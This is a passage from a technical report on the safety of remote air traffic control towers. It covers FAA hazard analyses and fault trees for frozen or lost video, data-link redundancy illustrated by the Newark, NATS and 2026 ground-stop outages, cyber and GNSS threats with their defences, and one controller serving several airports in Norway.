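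Eight members rated the frozen picture major. The ninth, from an FAA office designated ANG-C5, wrote a dissent rating it minor. Drawing on experience at Leesburg and Fort Collins, the dissent argued that a frozen screen is easy to notice because trees and flags stop blowing, clouds stop drifting and no pixel changes. It added that the panel's scenario required five things to go wrong together:

- The controller does not detect the frozen screen.
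- The two aircraft are on different screens.
- The controller does not notice that the departing aircraft seems not to have moved.
- The departing aircraft does not soon appear on a neighbouring screen that still works.
- The arriving aircraft is too close for the controller to redirect it or check with the other pilot.

The dissent argued that even then, the departing aircraft might already be safely away or might never have moved. If it were still rolling, the controller could ask its pilot for reports and send the arriving aircraft around, so the worst result would be a category C incursion. If the screen froze when there was no traffic, the next pilot would have to call by radio, and the controller would discover the fault before two aircraft came into conflict.

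This argument is strong for one frozen screen on a breezy day. It is weaker when the whole picture freezes, because no neighbouring screen would be working, and weaker still on a calm night. A radio call might not expose the fault quickly either. Even a working system may not show a distant aircraft, so a controller who cannot see an aircraft that has just reported in has no particular reason to suspect the screen. The trees and flags also don't help controllers notice a delayed picture, because they keep moving in it. The panel unanimously rated an equal delay on all screens as major.

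### Incursion data from conventional towers

A major rating would normally have required the picture to meet strict development standards. FAA management asked the safety team to examine whether existing barriers, such as pilots' vigilance, could justify looser standards. The team answered in the FAA's *Allocation Report* (September 2021), which uses fault trees, diagrams that combine the probabilities of individual failures into the probability of an accident or incident, in this case a category B incursion.

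The team began with runway incursions at conventional towers from October 2016 through the end of 2019, leaving out 2020 because of the pandemic. It kept only incursions in good visibility at airports without surface-surveillance radar, and excluded airports in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports. The team would have preferred to study only single-runway airports in Class D airspace, but these had too few incursions. Incursion rates differed little among the four datasets it compared, so the wider selection probably did not distort the rates much.

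The chosen data contained 15 incursions in category B, 1,227 in category C and 2,310 in category D. Category C incursions occurred about 12.3 times per million take-offs and landings, and category B incursions about 0.15 times. The FAA attributed 773 of the category C incursions to pilots, 326 to controllers and 128 to vehicles or pedestrians.

The team then asked what had stopped the category C incursions from becoming more serious. The incident reports did not record whether an intervention had worked, so team members judged this from the descriptions. They credited the controller when the controller told someone to take evasive action, and the pilot when a pilot took it unprompted.

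In these records, pilots stopped the incursion from getting worse in about 14% of cases, and either a pilot or a controller did so in about 67%. Controllers must therefore have done so far more often than pilots, in at least 53% of cases, or about 62% if the team treated the two kinds of intervention as independent. Pilots on their own might succeed more than 14% of the time, because in many cases a controller may have spoken before the pilot needed to act.

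In the remaining third of cases nobody intervened, yet very few incursions reached category B. The team attributed the difference to position and timing. An aircraft that crosses the line when the nearest traffic is far away causes no close encounter, even if nobody reacts. The team calculated how often the positions and timing were dangerous, which it called the "critical system state":

chance of dangerous timing = category B rate ÷ (chance that nobody intervenes × category C rate)

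= 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ (0.33 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.038

By this estimate, about one in 26 incursions would become category B if nobody intervened. (One table in the *Allocation Report* gives the figure as 0.38, but the calculations use 0.038.) The team calculated this rate as what remains after accounting for interventions, so any mistake in judging the interventions carries over into it.

### The two fault trees

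The FAA built one tree for a lost picture and another for a false picture. In each, it worked backwards from an acceptable rate of category B runway incursions to the highest acceptable chance that the remote tower fails.

| Step | Lost picture | False picture |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a category C incursion | 1.23 × 10⁻⁵, from any ordinary cause | 1, because the false picture is assumed to cause one |
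| Chance of dangerous timing | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Chance that the pilot fails to intervene | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chance that the controller fails to intervene | 1 | 1 |
| Acceptable rate of category B incursions from this failure | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Highest acceptable chance of failure | 0.25 | 3.06 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last row is the acceptable rate divided by the four numbers above it. In both trees, the FAA assumed that the controller could not help, because a controller with no picture or a false one may not see the conflict.

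**Lost picture.** The result of 0.25 means that a tower could be without its picture during a quarter of all take-offs and landings and still meet the safety target. The FAA considered that operationally unacceptable and instead set a limit based on engineering judgement, which requires an average of at least 2,190 hours between critical failures, or about one failure every three months of continuous running. The probability of a failure in 120 seconds is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. With this limit, the tree predicts 6.1 × 10⁻¹² category B incursions per operation from lost pictures, about 25,000 times fewer than already occur from all causes.

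That prediction is so low partly because the tree treats the blackout and the incursion as independent. It counts only cases in which the screens happen to fail during an incursion with another cause. In the unions' scenario, the blackout helps cause the incursion, because the controller can no longer correct a plan already under way.

As a rough calculation, suppose one blackout in a hundred led to a category C incursion in this way. The tree would then predict about 5 × 10⁻⁹ category B incursions per operation, roughly 800 times the FAA's figure but only about 3% of the present rate. If the timing were dangerous in all of those cases, the figure would rise to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ and the present rate would nearly double. The FAA's conclusion that a lost picture adds little risk therefore holds even with a fairly large error, but not in the worst case.

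**False picture.** A false picture can mislead the controller into causing an incursion, so this tree needs no other cause. The FAA accepted one additional category B incursion per million operations from such failures. That would raise the total from 0.15 to 1.15 per million, more than seven times the existing rate. The FAA justified the target by noting that the total falls near the middle of its usual range for major hazards, from one in 100,000 to one in ten million.

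The real increase should be much smaller, because the FAA made several cautious assumptions. It assumed that traffic is always at its peak and that controllers neither notice the false picture nor step in once a conflict begins. It also assumed that every false picture causes a category C incursion, although a screen that freezes while showing an empty taxiway causes none. But the FAA did not estimate the actual rate, so the calculation sets an upper limit on what the agency will tolerate and does not show that a remote tower would be as safe as a staffed one.

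The assumption about traffic depends on whether the FAA used average or specific risk. For a lost picture, it used average risk, which spreads the danger over quiet and busy periods. For a false picture, it used specific risk, so the limit must hold even at the worst moment.

The FAA also had to decide how long an aircraft is exposed to a false picture. It started with 60 seconds, enough for an aircraft to descend from 200 feet, land and slow down. It doubled this to 120 seconds after considering "line up and wait", in which a controller lets an aircraft onto the runway to wait for take-off clearance. The wait can last up to 90 seconds, and a take-off or landing typically occupies the runway for another 30.

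### Whether pilots' vigilance should count

A design assurance level is a grade that fixes how rigorously software or hardware must be developed, set by the harm its failure could do. The grades for functions and hardware run from A, the strictest, to E, and those for software from AL1 to AL6. After counting the barriers, the FAA lowered the levels for the picture:

| Failure | Levels for a major hazard | Levels the FAA chose |
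|---|---|---|
| False picture | Function C, software AL3, hardware C | Function D, software AL4, hardware D |
| Lost picture | Function C, software AL3, hardware C | Function D, software AL5, hardware D |

The FAA based this step on ARP 4754A, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems. The guideline may allow a lower level if several independent events must coincide to cause the harm, but not if one failure can cause it alone. It covers equipment on aircraft and does not specifically address operating procedures, so the FAA adapted it to count pilots and controllers as barriers. The FAA also noted that the immediate result of a false picture, a category C incursion, is only a minor event on the FAA's own scale.

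Most of the panel had not accepted pilots' vigilance as a reason to rate the loss of the picture as a minor hazard. The *Allocation Report* kept the rating at major but used the same vigilance to help justify applying the development standards for a minor hazard. These positions are consistent because severity describes the worst credible outcome, while the assurance level can also reflect how many other things must go wrong for it to happen. But the lower standards are justified only if the barriers, such as pilots' vigilance, are real and independent.

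Pilots' vigilance has little effect on these limits. If pilots never intervened, the highest acceptable chance of a false picture would fall only from 3.06 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the limit for a lost picture from 0.25 to about 0.21. Almost all of the reduction in risk comes from the timing figure, which divides the risk by 26 on the assumption that the other aircraft is usually far enough away.

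Pilots' vigilance is also a less independent safeguard against a false picture than against a dark screen. A controller whose screens go dark can tell pilots, who will presumably look harder. But when the picture is false, pilots hear a controller who sounds normal and has just given them a clearance. The FAA used the same 14% success rate for vigilance in both cases, although its panel had worried that pilots would trust the tower for too long.

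A more serious weakness is that the timing figure comes from ordinary incursions, most of which began with a pilot's mistake, often with no other aircraft close by. An incursion caused by a false picture would begin with a controller giving a clearance that conflicts with other traffic, so another aircraft or vehicle is more likely to be near. The FAA's data offer some support for this concern. Line-up-and-wait procedures featured in 60 category C incursions and three in category B, or one category B incursion for every 20 in category C. Across all incursions the ratio was one to 82. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that the chance of dangerous timing varies with the kind of operation. The FAA also assumed peak traffic for a false picture but used a timing figure from traffic of every density.

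If dangerous timing were ten times as likely, the acceptable chance of a false picture would be ten times lower. The FAA's cautious assumptions may offset this, since the agency expected them to overstate the risk by a factor of ten or more, but it measured neither effect. The numerical limit is therefore plausible but not well established.

The case for lower assurance levels is weaker. A frozen or delayed picture may well come from a software design error. Such errors do not occur at a steady, measurable rate, as failures from wear can, so rigorous development is one of the main protections against them. If less rigour is allowed because other aircraft are usually far away, safety depends more on the system's ability to detect its own faults.

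### Limits on failures and alarms

The FAA's 2021 assessment proposed some initial limits, which changed considerably by the FAA's June 2024 draft requirements:

| Requirement | Assessment, April 2021 | Draft, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an undetected false picture (integrity) | At most 1 × 10⁻⁶ per 60 seconds | At most 3 × 10⁻⁵ in any 120 seconds |
| What counts as misleading | A delay beyond the latency limit | Any failure that contributes to a major hazard |
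| Time to warn the controller | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Chance of losing the picture (continuity) | Not yet set | At most 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per 120 seconds |
| Switch to backup equipment | Not set | 3 seconds if automatic, 30 if manual |
| Average repair time | Not set | 2 hours |

The alarm became faster and the definition of misleading information broader, but the integrity limit became 15 times looser for the same length of time. A system always exactly at the new limit would show an undetected false picture about once every 1,100 hours. The continuity limit, which covers losing the picture, works out at once every 2,190 hours. The FAA therefore permits an undetected false picture, the more dangerous failure, to be twice as likely as a lost picture over the same interval. The comparison is not exact, because the integrity limit applies at the worst moment and the continuity limit applies on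 average, so a compliant system should usually show a false picture less often than once every 1,100 hours.

Together, the continuity and repair limits imply that the picture is available about 99.9% of the time. That allows around eight hours without it in a year of continuous operation, not counting time spent waiting for a technician or a spare part. The FAA matches this figure to its "essential" category of service. If an essential service is lost, air traffic control can maintain safety by handling less traffic. This is hard to square with the panel's view that a sudden loss of the picture could lead to a category B incursion.

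When the system detects a false picture or a loss in the critical area, it must sound an alarm, show a visual warning and mark the main display as degraded. Controllers may continue only if the airport's contingency plan covers that failure. A working alarm makes a false picture more like a dark screen, because the controller knows not to trust it. The one-second limit starts when the picture becomes misleading, so it includes the time the system takes to detect the fault.

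The FAA suggests that manufacturers test the alarm by causing a fault for each of the system's monitors while the network carries its heaviest expected load, and timing how long the warning takes. When the test involves switching to a backup manually, the tester should be trained but not an expert, and should not know which fault is coming or when.

These tests cover only faults that the designers have built a monitor to detect. A long trial could provide evidence about the others. If a system ran for about 3,300 hours (four and a half months nonstop) without an undetected false picture, the trial would show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit under the conditions tested. The picture would need an independent check throughout, because otherwise nobody would know whether the system had missed a fault.

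## Lost data links, power cuts and cyber attacks

A remote tower depends on its cameras, its screens and the link between the airfield and the control room. If the link fails, the controller cannot see the airfield, even if every camera still works.

### What connects the airfield to the control room

The FAA's June 2024 draft covers control rooms located at the one airport they serve. It calls for a closed point-to-point network, which carries data only between the airfield and the control room. At Bartow, the whole link is about 600 feet long. An operator whose control room is hundreds of kilometres away usually has to rent capacity from telecom companies, whose cables may share ducts, bridges and exchanges.

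| Part | What it needs | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Two links on separate routes, each able to carry the full picture | The screens go dark or the picture breaks up |
| Controllers' radio | Transmitters at the airfield and a different route from the video | The controller cannot warn pilots |
| Telephone lines | A route that survives the loss of the video link | The controller cannot reach the radar facility or the fire service |
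| Signal lamp and runway lights | A control link and a switch at the airfield | The controller cannot signal to pilots or change the lights |
| Clocks | A common time reference and an accurate local clock in reserve | Images fall out of step, and delay alarms become unreliable |
| Power | Batteries that last until a generator starts, at both ends | Either end can black out the picture |

The telecom company's equipment along the route needs backup power too, and the airport and the control room may have no say over it.

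The radio needs particular care because the FAA panel members who rated a dark screen as a minor hazard assumed that the controller could still talk to pilots. That assumption fails if the radio and the video share a cable.

### Why two links may be little better than one

A link that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If a second link is equally reliable and fails independently, both are down at once for 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the time, which is about 32 seconds a year.

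This multiplication is valid only if the failure of one link makes the failure of the other no more likely. An excavator can cut a duct that contains both cables, a supplier can take down both circuits during maintenance, or the routers on both links can have the same software fault. Engineers call these common-cause failures. A simple model assumes that some fraction of each link's downtime, β, comes from causes that take down both:

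fraction of time both links are down = βu + ((1 − β)u)²

Here u is the fraction of time that a single link is down, in this case 0.001.

| Downtime from shared causes (β) | Availability of the pair | Time without either link each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9999% | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 99.999% | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| All | 99.9% | 8 hours 46 minutes |

If a tenth of the downtime comes from shared causes, those causes account for nearly all of the 53 minutes. Adding a third link exposed to the same causes would hardly reduce that time.

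An idle backup can also break without anyone noticing. If it breaks once a year and technicians test it once a month, it will be broken for an average of about 15 days before they find out, so it is ready only about 96% of the time. The pair would then be down for about 22 minutes a year, even if nothing caused both links to fail together. Sending the video over both links all the time avoids this problem, because an alarm can sound as soon as either copy stops arriving.

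### Newark, spring 2025

In spring 2025, controllers in Philadelphia twice lost radar and radio contact with aircraft around Newark, one of the main airports for New York City. They worked in an approach radar facility, not a remote tower, and Newark's tower controllers could still see out of their windows. But like remote tower controllers, the Philadelphia controllers relied on data sent from another location.

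The FAA had moved this work from New York to Philadelphia in 2024, partly because the New York facility was short of staff. According to the FAA (2025), the system that processes Newark's radar data stayed in New York, and telecom lines carried the data to Philadelphia.

The main line failed on 28 April. An FAA official told the Senate that the second line "did not kick in like it was designed to do," according to Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025). Three more failures followed within three weeks:

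| Date | What failed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Main line; the backup did not take over | No radar or radio for about 90 seconds |
| 9 May, 3:55 a.m. | Main and backup systems | Radar and radio disrupted for about 90 seconds |
| 11 May | One line; the backup worked | Radar stayed on; the FAA briefly slowed traffic |
| 19 May | Radio frequencies | No radio for about two seconds; radar stayed on |

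The Transportation Department blamed the April failure on a burnt copper wire, according to FLYING's *Duffy Requests Audit of FAA Handling of Newark Airspace*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy credited a software update with keeping the radar on when a line failed on 11 May (WHYY, *Software update keeps Newark airport radar online*, 2025). If he is right, Newark avoided a third blackout because the backup took over properly, not because a line had been added.

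Annual availability is a poor measure of danger, because an aircraft flying at 120 knots covers three nautical miles in 90 seconds. The two Newark blackouts lasted three minutes in total. If nothing else had failed that year, the service would have been available 99.9994% of the time, far better than the 99.9% implied by the FAA's draft for digital towers. The number of interruptions matters more than their total length. The draft allows an average of about one loss of the picture every three months, whereas the Newark blackouts were 11 days apart.

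Some controllers took time off to recover from the stress of the outages, and the FAA could not replace them quickly. The outages, staff shortages and runway construction led the FAA to limit Newark to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during the construction and 34 of each at other times.

In July 2025, the FAA switched to new fibre-optic lines on two separate paths. It also planned to process the radar data in Philadelphia, so that controllers there would no longer depend on the New York system. A remote tower, by contrast, has to depend on a link for its video, because the cameras have to be at the airport. Its operator can only make that link more reliable or keep another way of seeing the airfield.

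Newark shows that one failure can take away both the controller's view of the traffic and the means of warning pilots. Some of the lines there were old copper, so Newark is not a guide to how often a modern remote tower would lose its link.

### The UK flight-planning failure, August 2023

Britain's flight-planning system failed on 28 August 2023, and separate cables would not have prevented it. NATS, the company that runs the country's en route air traffic control, used the system to prepare flight plans for controllers. The failure did not involve a remote tower, and controllers kept their radar and radio. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

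The software searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next was Deauville, in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake, in North Dakota. The software accepted the match, which placed the aircraft's exit from UK airspace well before its entry. Because this was impossible, the system disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers, as its designers had intended.

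The backup took over, processed the same plan and disconnected itself for the same reason. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without receiving one with this combination of waypoints. NATS had specified that it must handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer's programmers left out the logic to do so.

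A remote tower could fail in a similar way if unusual data crashed its main video decoder and then an identical backup. Using different software for the backup would reduce this risk. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but told the reviewers that cost is the main obstacle to wider use. A cheaper precaution is to avoid passing the backup any input that has stopped the main system. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this. It should be easier with video, because losing a few frames does little harm, while losing a flight plan can corrupt later messages that amend it.

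NATS controllers' system also stored flight data four hours ahead, which gave managers time to reduce traffic before the data became too inaccurate to use. Staff could process only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 automatically in a busy period. Managers limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, but the reviewers found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure. A remote tower has no similar reserve because live video cannot be stored ahead, so its controllers have to act within seconds if the video fails.

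The repair was slow because the faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue and stopped the system again whenever engineers reconnected it. It was a public holiday, and the engineer who could fully restart the system took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not call the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer then found the solution in about 30 minutes. The FAA's two-hour limit on average repair time for a digital tower excludes time spent waiting for the right person.

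### The American ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, a network fault spread across 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, and the agency stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilised ageing equipment. The FAA's early findings pointed to radar equipment in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a router. The network recovered once L3Harris blocked both sites.

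The parties disagree about what caused the November national ground stop. The FAA's administrator told Congress that a technician had forced through a router change without realising that the main fibre line was faulty, which started a cascade on the backup copper line (NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026)). L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. The router's manufacturer says the device worked as the installer had configured it.

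All three explanations involve recent work on the network, so even an upgrade meant to improve reliability can cause an outage. The fault also reached centres far from where it began. A closed network should protect a digital tower from a flood of data elsewhere, but a remote tower centre that connects many airports through the same routers could have a similar failure of its own.

These three cases show how backups can fail, but they do not provide a failure rate for remote towers. Estimating one would require outage logs from those towers, with the cause and length of each interruption.

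### Deliberate attacks

Failure probabilities are of little use for assessing deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose the timing. In its calculation for a false picture, the FAA assumed that other traffic is usually too far away for a close encounter, but someone who wanted to cause a collision could wait until another aircraft was near.

An attacker with access to the video feed could replay an old recording of an empty runway. This would be harder to notice than a frozen picture because the scene would still move. To prevent this, the encoder can attach a time stamp and a cryptographic signature to the video so the control room can reject old or altered images. Signatures do not help if the attacker controls the encoder or the computer that displays the video after the check.

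Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, is more likely to blank the screens than to put false information on them. Controllers would notice at once, but the outage could last for days. The attack could also disable the main and backup computers together if they share a network and software, so the operator needs clean copies of its files kept offline.

A closed network does not keep out people who have legitimate access. In September 2014, a contract employee set fire to communications equipment at the FAA's en route centre near Chicago. The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that the centre's security protocols lacked the controls to keep out a contract employee who no longer worked there. FAA officials said their policies had focused on external threats. At a remote tower, the maintenance terminal would give an insider similar power to disrupt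 operations, because it can change the software and network settings from either end of the link.

The FAA's draft covers some of these threats better than others:

| Threat | What the draft covers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Closed network, passwords, remote access | Stolen passwords and compromised suppliers |
| False video | Alarm for misleading information | The security chapter has no separate heading on proving that video is genuine |
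| Ransomware | Protection against malicious software | Software shared by the main and backup systems |
| Insider | Access levels, event logs, security audits | Damage done before anyone checks the logs |
| False ADS-B positions | Outside the draft's scope | Each airport's safety case has to address them |

Security rules also depend on people to apply them. The inspector general examined the FAA's own 45 high-impact systems between October 2024 and January 2026 and found outdated standards and untracked vulnerabilities, according to FedScoop. The draft covers systems that the FAA does not own, and a small airport is likely to have far fewer security specialists than the FAA.

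### Jamming and false positions

Signals from navigation satellites are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Jamming can stop an aircraft from broadcasting a usable ADS-B position, so its label may disappear from the controller's screen. Spoofing can make the aircraft broadcast a false position that looks normal. ADS-B messages also carry no digital signature, so an attacker with a suitable transmitter can broadcast messages for an aircraft that does not exist.

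Cameras provide an independent check on labels, because a false one may appear over empty sky. But labels are most useful for aircraft only a few pixels wide, which are the hardest to check by eye. A better check is to compare when the same message reaches several ground receivers. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the reported position is wrong by kilometres, the arrival times usually do not match it.

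Jamming can also affect the video, because many networks set their clocks by navigation satellites. If the signal disappears, a clock that drifts by one part in a million takes about 28 hours to be off by 0.1 seconds, EUROCAE's limit. Spoofing is more dangerous because it can shift a clock without any obvious loss of signal, and old images might then pass as current ones. A second, independent time source guards against this.

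### After the screens go dark

If the picture fails and the backup does not take over, the controller must stop the traffic or hand it over. The FAA's experts expected this to take 60 to 120 seconds.

Over the next few minutes, the controller or a supervisor calls the radar facility, which holds instrument flights or diverts them to other airports. Delaying departures elsewhere reduces later traffic, but aircraft already on their way still need enough fuel to wait or divert.

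At a small American airport, pilots in the traffic pattern can start announcing their positions to one another, as they would at an airport without a tower. Local pilots are often used to this because many American towers close at night. A sudden change on a busy afternoon is harder, because some pilots may miss the announcement that the tower has stopped service and keep waiting for instructions. If the radio has failed too, there may be no announcement unless someone at the airport has a separate radio. A busy airline airport such as London City would more likely stop all arrivals and departures.

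Controllers may then move to a spare control room. This helps if the fault is in the original room, but not if the camera mast is broken. If the data link has failed, it helps only if the spare room has its own separate link. CANSO sees no indication that a digital tower used as a backup needs a different configuration or lower minimum requirements than one in everyday use, although temporary facilities may not have to meet the same certification standards.

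A mobile tower at the airfield works without the cameras or the long data link. But someone has to bring it, and it needs controllers who are qualified for that airport. If they all work at a centre hundreds of kilometres away, they may take hours to arrive. The operator could keep some on call near the airport, but that would lose part of the saving from moving controllers to the centre.

A power cut disrupts a conventional tower less than a remote one. Controllers on site can still see the airfield through the window, and with a battery-powered radio and signal lamp they can handle at least some traffic in daylight. A remote tower needs power at the airfield, in the control room and along the link between them.

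A remote tower can have the advantage over a conventional one in a fire. Controllers who evacuate a conventional tower lose their view and most of their equipment at once, although they may be able to provide a limited service from a vehicle with a portable radio. If a remote control room burns, the cameras and transmitters at the airfield still work, and controllers can use them from a spare control room elsewhere. However, evacuating a centre that serves many airports interrupts service at all of them.

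## One controller for several airports

Bringing controllers together in one building lets an operator share them between airports. The operator can staff the building in three ways. Each airport can keep its own controller, a controller qualified at two airports can serve them one at a time, or a controller can serve two or more airports at once, with aircraft moving at each.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome air traffic services* (2023) classes service as multiple mode only when one controller serves more than one airport at the same time. A controller who switches between airports, serving one at a time, is working in "single mode".

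| Practice | Where it is in use, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Several airports in one building, one controller each | Sweden and Norway |
| One person switching between airports | Norway, whose regulator approved it in 2022 |
| One person serving several airports at once | Norway, in a live trial since February 2026 |

Multiple mode is very new. According to a working paper published by ICAO (2018), the United Nations' aviation agency, nobody was using it operationally at the time. EASA still knew of no operational use in 2023.

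### Two airports at once in Norway

Avinor, a state-owned company that runs 43 Norwegian airports, opened its current remote tower centre in Bodø in 2022. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *The multiplier effect of SESAR remote towers*, the centre serves 14 airports, the farthest nearly 1,000 kilometres away, and most of them have 5,000 to 10,000 take-offs and landings a year. Avinor's *Remote Towers* lists seven more airports to be added, most of them in 2026 or 2027.

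The centre has 16 working positions, each able to serve up to three airports, but in the live trial one person handles at most two at once. The pairs are Rørvik–Namsos, Mehamn–Hasvik, Vardø–Berlevåg and Røst–Svolvær, according to ATC Network's *Avinor starts multiple airport operations trials*. Avinor has set criteria for switching multiple mode on and off, and is evaluating the trial with the Norwegian regulator and the airline Widerøe.

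The trial's participants are flight information officers, who do not issue clearances. It therefore shows how well one person can follow two airports, but not what happens when that person also issues clearances at both. A controller's mix-up could do more harm than an information officer's, because pilots expect to follow clearances. But a controller can delay an aircraft at one airport while dealing with traffic at the other, which an information officer can do only by arranging it with others.

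The centre also uses an intermediate arrangement in which one officer is responsible for two airports, on two separate sets of screens, but aircraft may not move at both at the same time. Duestad (2025), the centre's head of operations, describes this arrangement in *Utvikling av senter for fjernstyrte tårn for lufttrafikktjenester*.

Multiple mode took longer to introduce than Avinor had planned. International Airport Review's *Avinor’s digital Remote Tower Centre is one step closer to multiple towers* (2022) gave 2024 as the target, and Duestad's April 2025 presentation gave 29 April.

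### How often two airports need attention together

A simple calculation can estimate how often one person would have to deal with two airports at once. Suppose each airport has two movements (take-offs or landings) an hour for 16 hours a day. That makes about 11,700 a year, slightly more than most of the Bodø airports handle. Suppose also that movements occur at random and independently at each airport, and that each movement needs attention only in the two-minute period in which it falls.

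The chance that an airport needs attention in a given two-minute period is then:

p = 1 − e^(−movements per hour × 2/60)

If an airport has two movements an hour, the chance p that it needs attention is about 6.4%. The chance that two such airports both need attention is p², and the chance that at least two out of three do is 3p² − 2p³.

| Movements an hour at each airport | Two airports: both need attention | Three airports: at least two need attention |
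|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% of periods (2 a day) | 1.2% (6 a day) |
| 5 | 2.4% (11 a day) | 6.3% (30 a day) |
| 10 | 8.0% (39 a day) | 19.6% (94 a day) |

At the quietest airports, giving a controller a third airport instead of two nearly triples the number of clashes, because three airports form three pairs instead of one. Increasing traffic from two movements an hour to five at each of two airports has an even larger effect, producing more than five times as many clashes.

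The SESAR Joint Undertaking's research suggests that one position can handle two airports with 15,000 to 40,000 movements a year each, or three with fewer than 15,000 each. With the same 16-hour day, traffic would clash in about 4.2% of periods for two airports with 40,000 movements each and about 1.9% for three with 15,000 each, so by this measure the two busier airports are harder to combine.

The table probably understates the problem. It leaves out clashes that fall across two periods, such as a landing at 10:01 and another elsewhere at 10:03. Counting every pair of movements less than two minutes apart would roughly double the figure for two quiet airports, to about four a day. Many movements also need more than two minutes of attention. If each needed four, both airports would need attention at once about 1.6% of the time, nearly four times as often.

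Schedules and weather both affect whether flights at different airports overlap. An airline can schedule its flights so that they do not overlap, but if a snowstorm delays flights at two neighbouring airports, they may all arrive together when it clears.

A single airport with four movements an hour would also have two or more movements in about 0.8% of two-minute periods. Dividing the same traffic between two airports doesn't change that percentage, but in about half of these cases the aircraft are at different airports. They cannot collide with each other, though the controller has to look in two places. This is consistent with EASA's report that, in SESAR trials, total traffic and its complexity generally affected workload more than the number of airports did.

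The number of movements is also an incomplete measure of a controller's workload. In simulations, Indra, which supplies the traffic management system at Bodø, found that a light aircraft needs closer watching than a scheduled flight on instruments. An airport without a parallel taxiway also needs more attention, because aircraft have to taxi along the runway.

### Instructions for the wrong airport

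Duestad lists six new risks in multiple mode, and three of them are mix-ups. An officer may give information to an aircraft or vehicle at the wrong airport, a pilot or driver may act on a message meant for someone at the other airport, or the officer may confuse the two airports. The other three are overload, a radio channel too busy to get a message through, and late or false information from the equipment.

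Runway numbers come from compass direction, so two airports may each have a runway 27. The risk of confusing the two depends partly on how the operator sets up the radio. If each airport keeps a separate frequency, pilots hear only the traffic at their own airport. But they may call while the controller is talking to the other airport, and the controller may select the wrong transmitter.

The alternative is to link the frequencies so that everyone hears every message. Pilots then know when the controller is busy, and the controller cannot pick the wrong transmitter. However, a pilot waiting to take off at one airport could hear a clearance for an aircraft at the other and accept it by mistake. SESAR trials favoured linked frequencies for aircraft and separate ones for ground vehicles. EASA suggests including the airport's name in clearances where runway numbers are similar, and giving the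 vehicles at each airport a distinct series of call signs. Adding the name makes those clearances longer, and the channel already carries the traffic of two airports.

A controller must also remember which rules and conditions apply at each airport. The *Remote Tower Provisional Policy* (2025) of IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, gives the example of one airport where pilots follow green taxiway lights and another where they need spoken taxi instructions. Telling a pilot at the second airport to "follow the green" could cause a runway incursion. A controller might also read out the wind from the wrong airport or forget that only one of them has a closed taxiway.

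Avinor tries to reduce these errors with a standard screen layout that places the views of the two airports one above the other, normally with the more complex one at the bottom. Officers may swap the views only when there is little to do, because they need time to adjust to a new scanning pattern. Duestad says methodical scanning is important with two airports and indispensable with three, but that the centre does not yet have enough experience to know which pattern works best.

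IFATCA also cites a laboratory finding that people can attentively track only about four moving objects. This does not limit a controller to four aircraft, because controllers do not have to follow every aircraft continuously and can use flight data displays and radio reports to keep track of the others. A more relevant measure is how long a runway goes unwatched while the controller looks at another airport, which researchers can record with eye tracking. IFATCA quotes Kearney, Li and Braithwaite (2023), who call visual scanning the main safety concern because one controller may take over tasks that up to four used to perform.

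### Emergencies and handovers

A controller is much more likely to face an emergency at one airport and ordinary traffic at another than two emergencies at the same time, which would be rare. If an emergency fully occupied the controller for an hour, the chance of at least one movement in that time at a second airport that averages two an hour would be about 86%. With two more airports like that to look after, instead of one, the chance would be about 98%. If a colleague could take over the other traffic within five minutes, those chances would fall to about 15% and 28%.

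When one airport has an emergency, EASA recommends three responses: stopping or delaying traffic at the other airports, moving that airport to a separate position, and calling in another qualified controller. The last two work only if a qualified controller is free, so a centre with too few spare staff loses much of this protection.

A handover also adds work just when the controller has least time for it. The controller must describe the traffic to a colleague, who then needs time to form a mental picture of it. IFATCA reports that in a SESAR trial of a centre where a supervisor moved airports between controllers, workload rose for a few minutes during these transfers. The change of displays confused controllers and temporarily reduced their awareness of the traffic. The supervisor also found it hard to recognise traffic peaks and separate the airports in time.

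These results favour dividing airports between controllers before anyone is struggling, based on the timetable and the weather forecast. This is easier at airports with mostly scheduled flights, such as those controlled from Bodø, than at an American airport where private pilots arrive unannounced. Avinor is also adding a support role for multiple mode, and the standard screen layout is meant to let the person in that role step in quickly.

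### What the trials have tested

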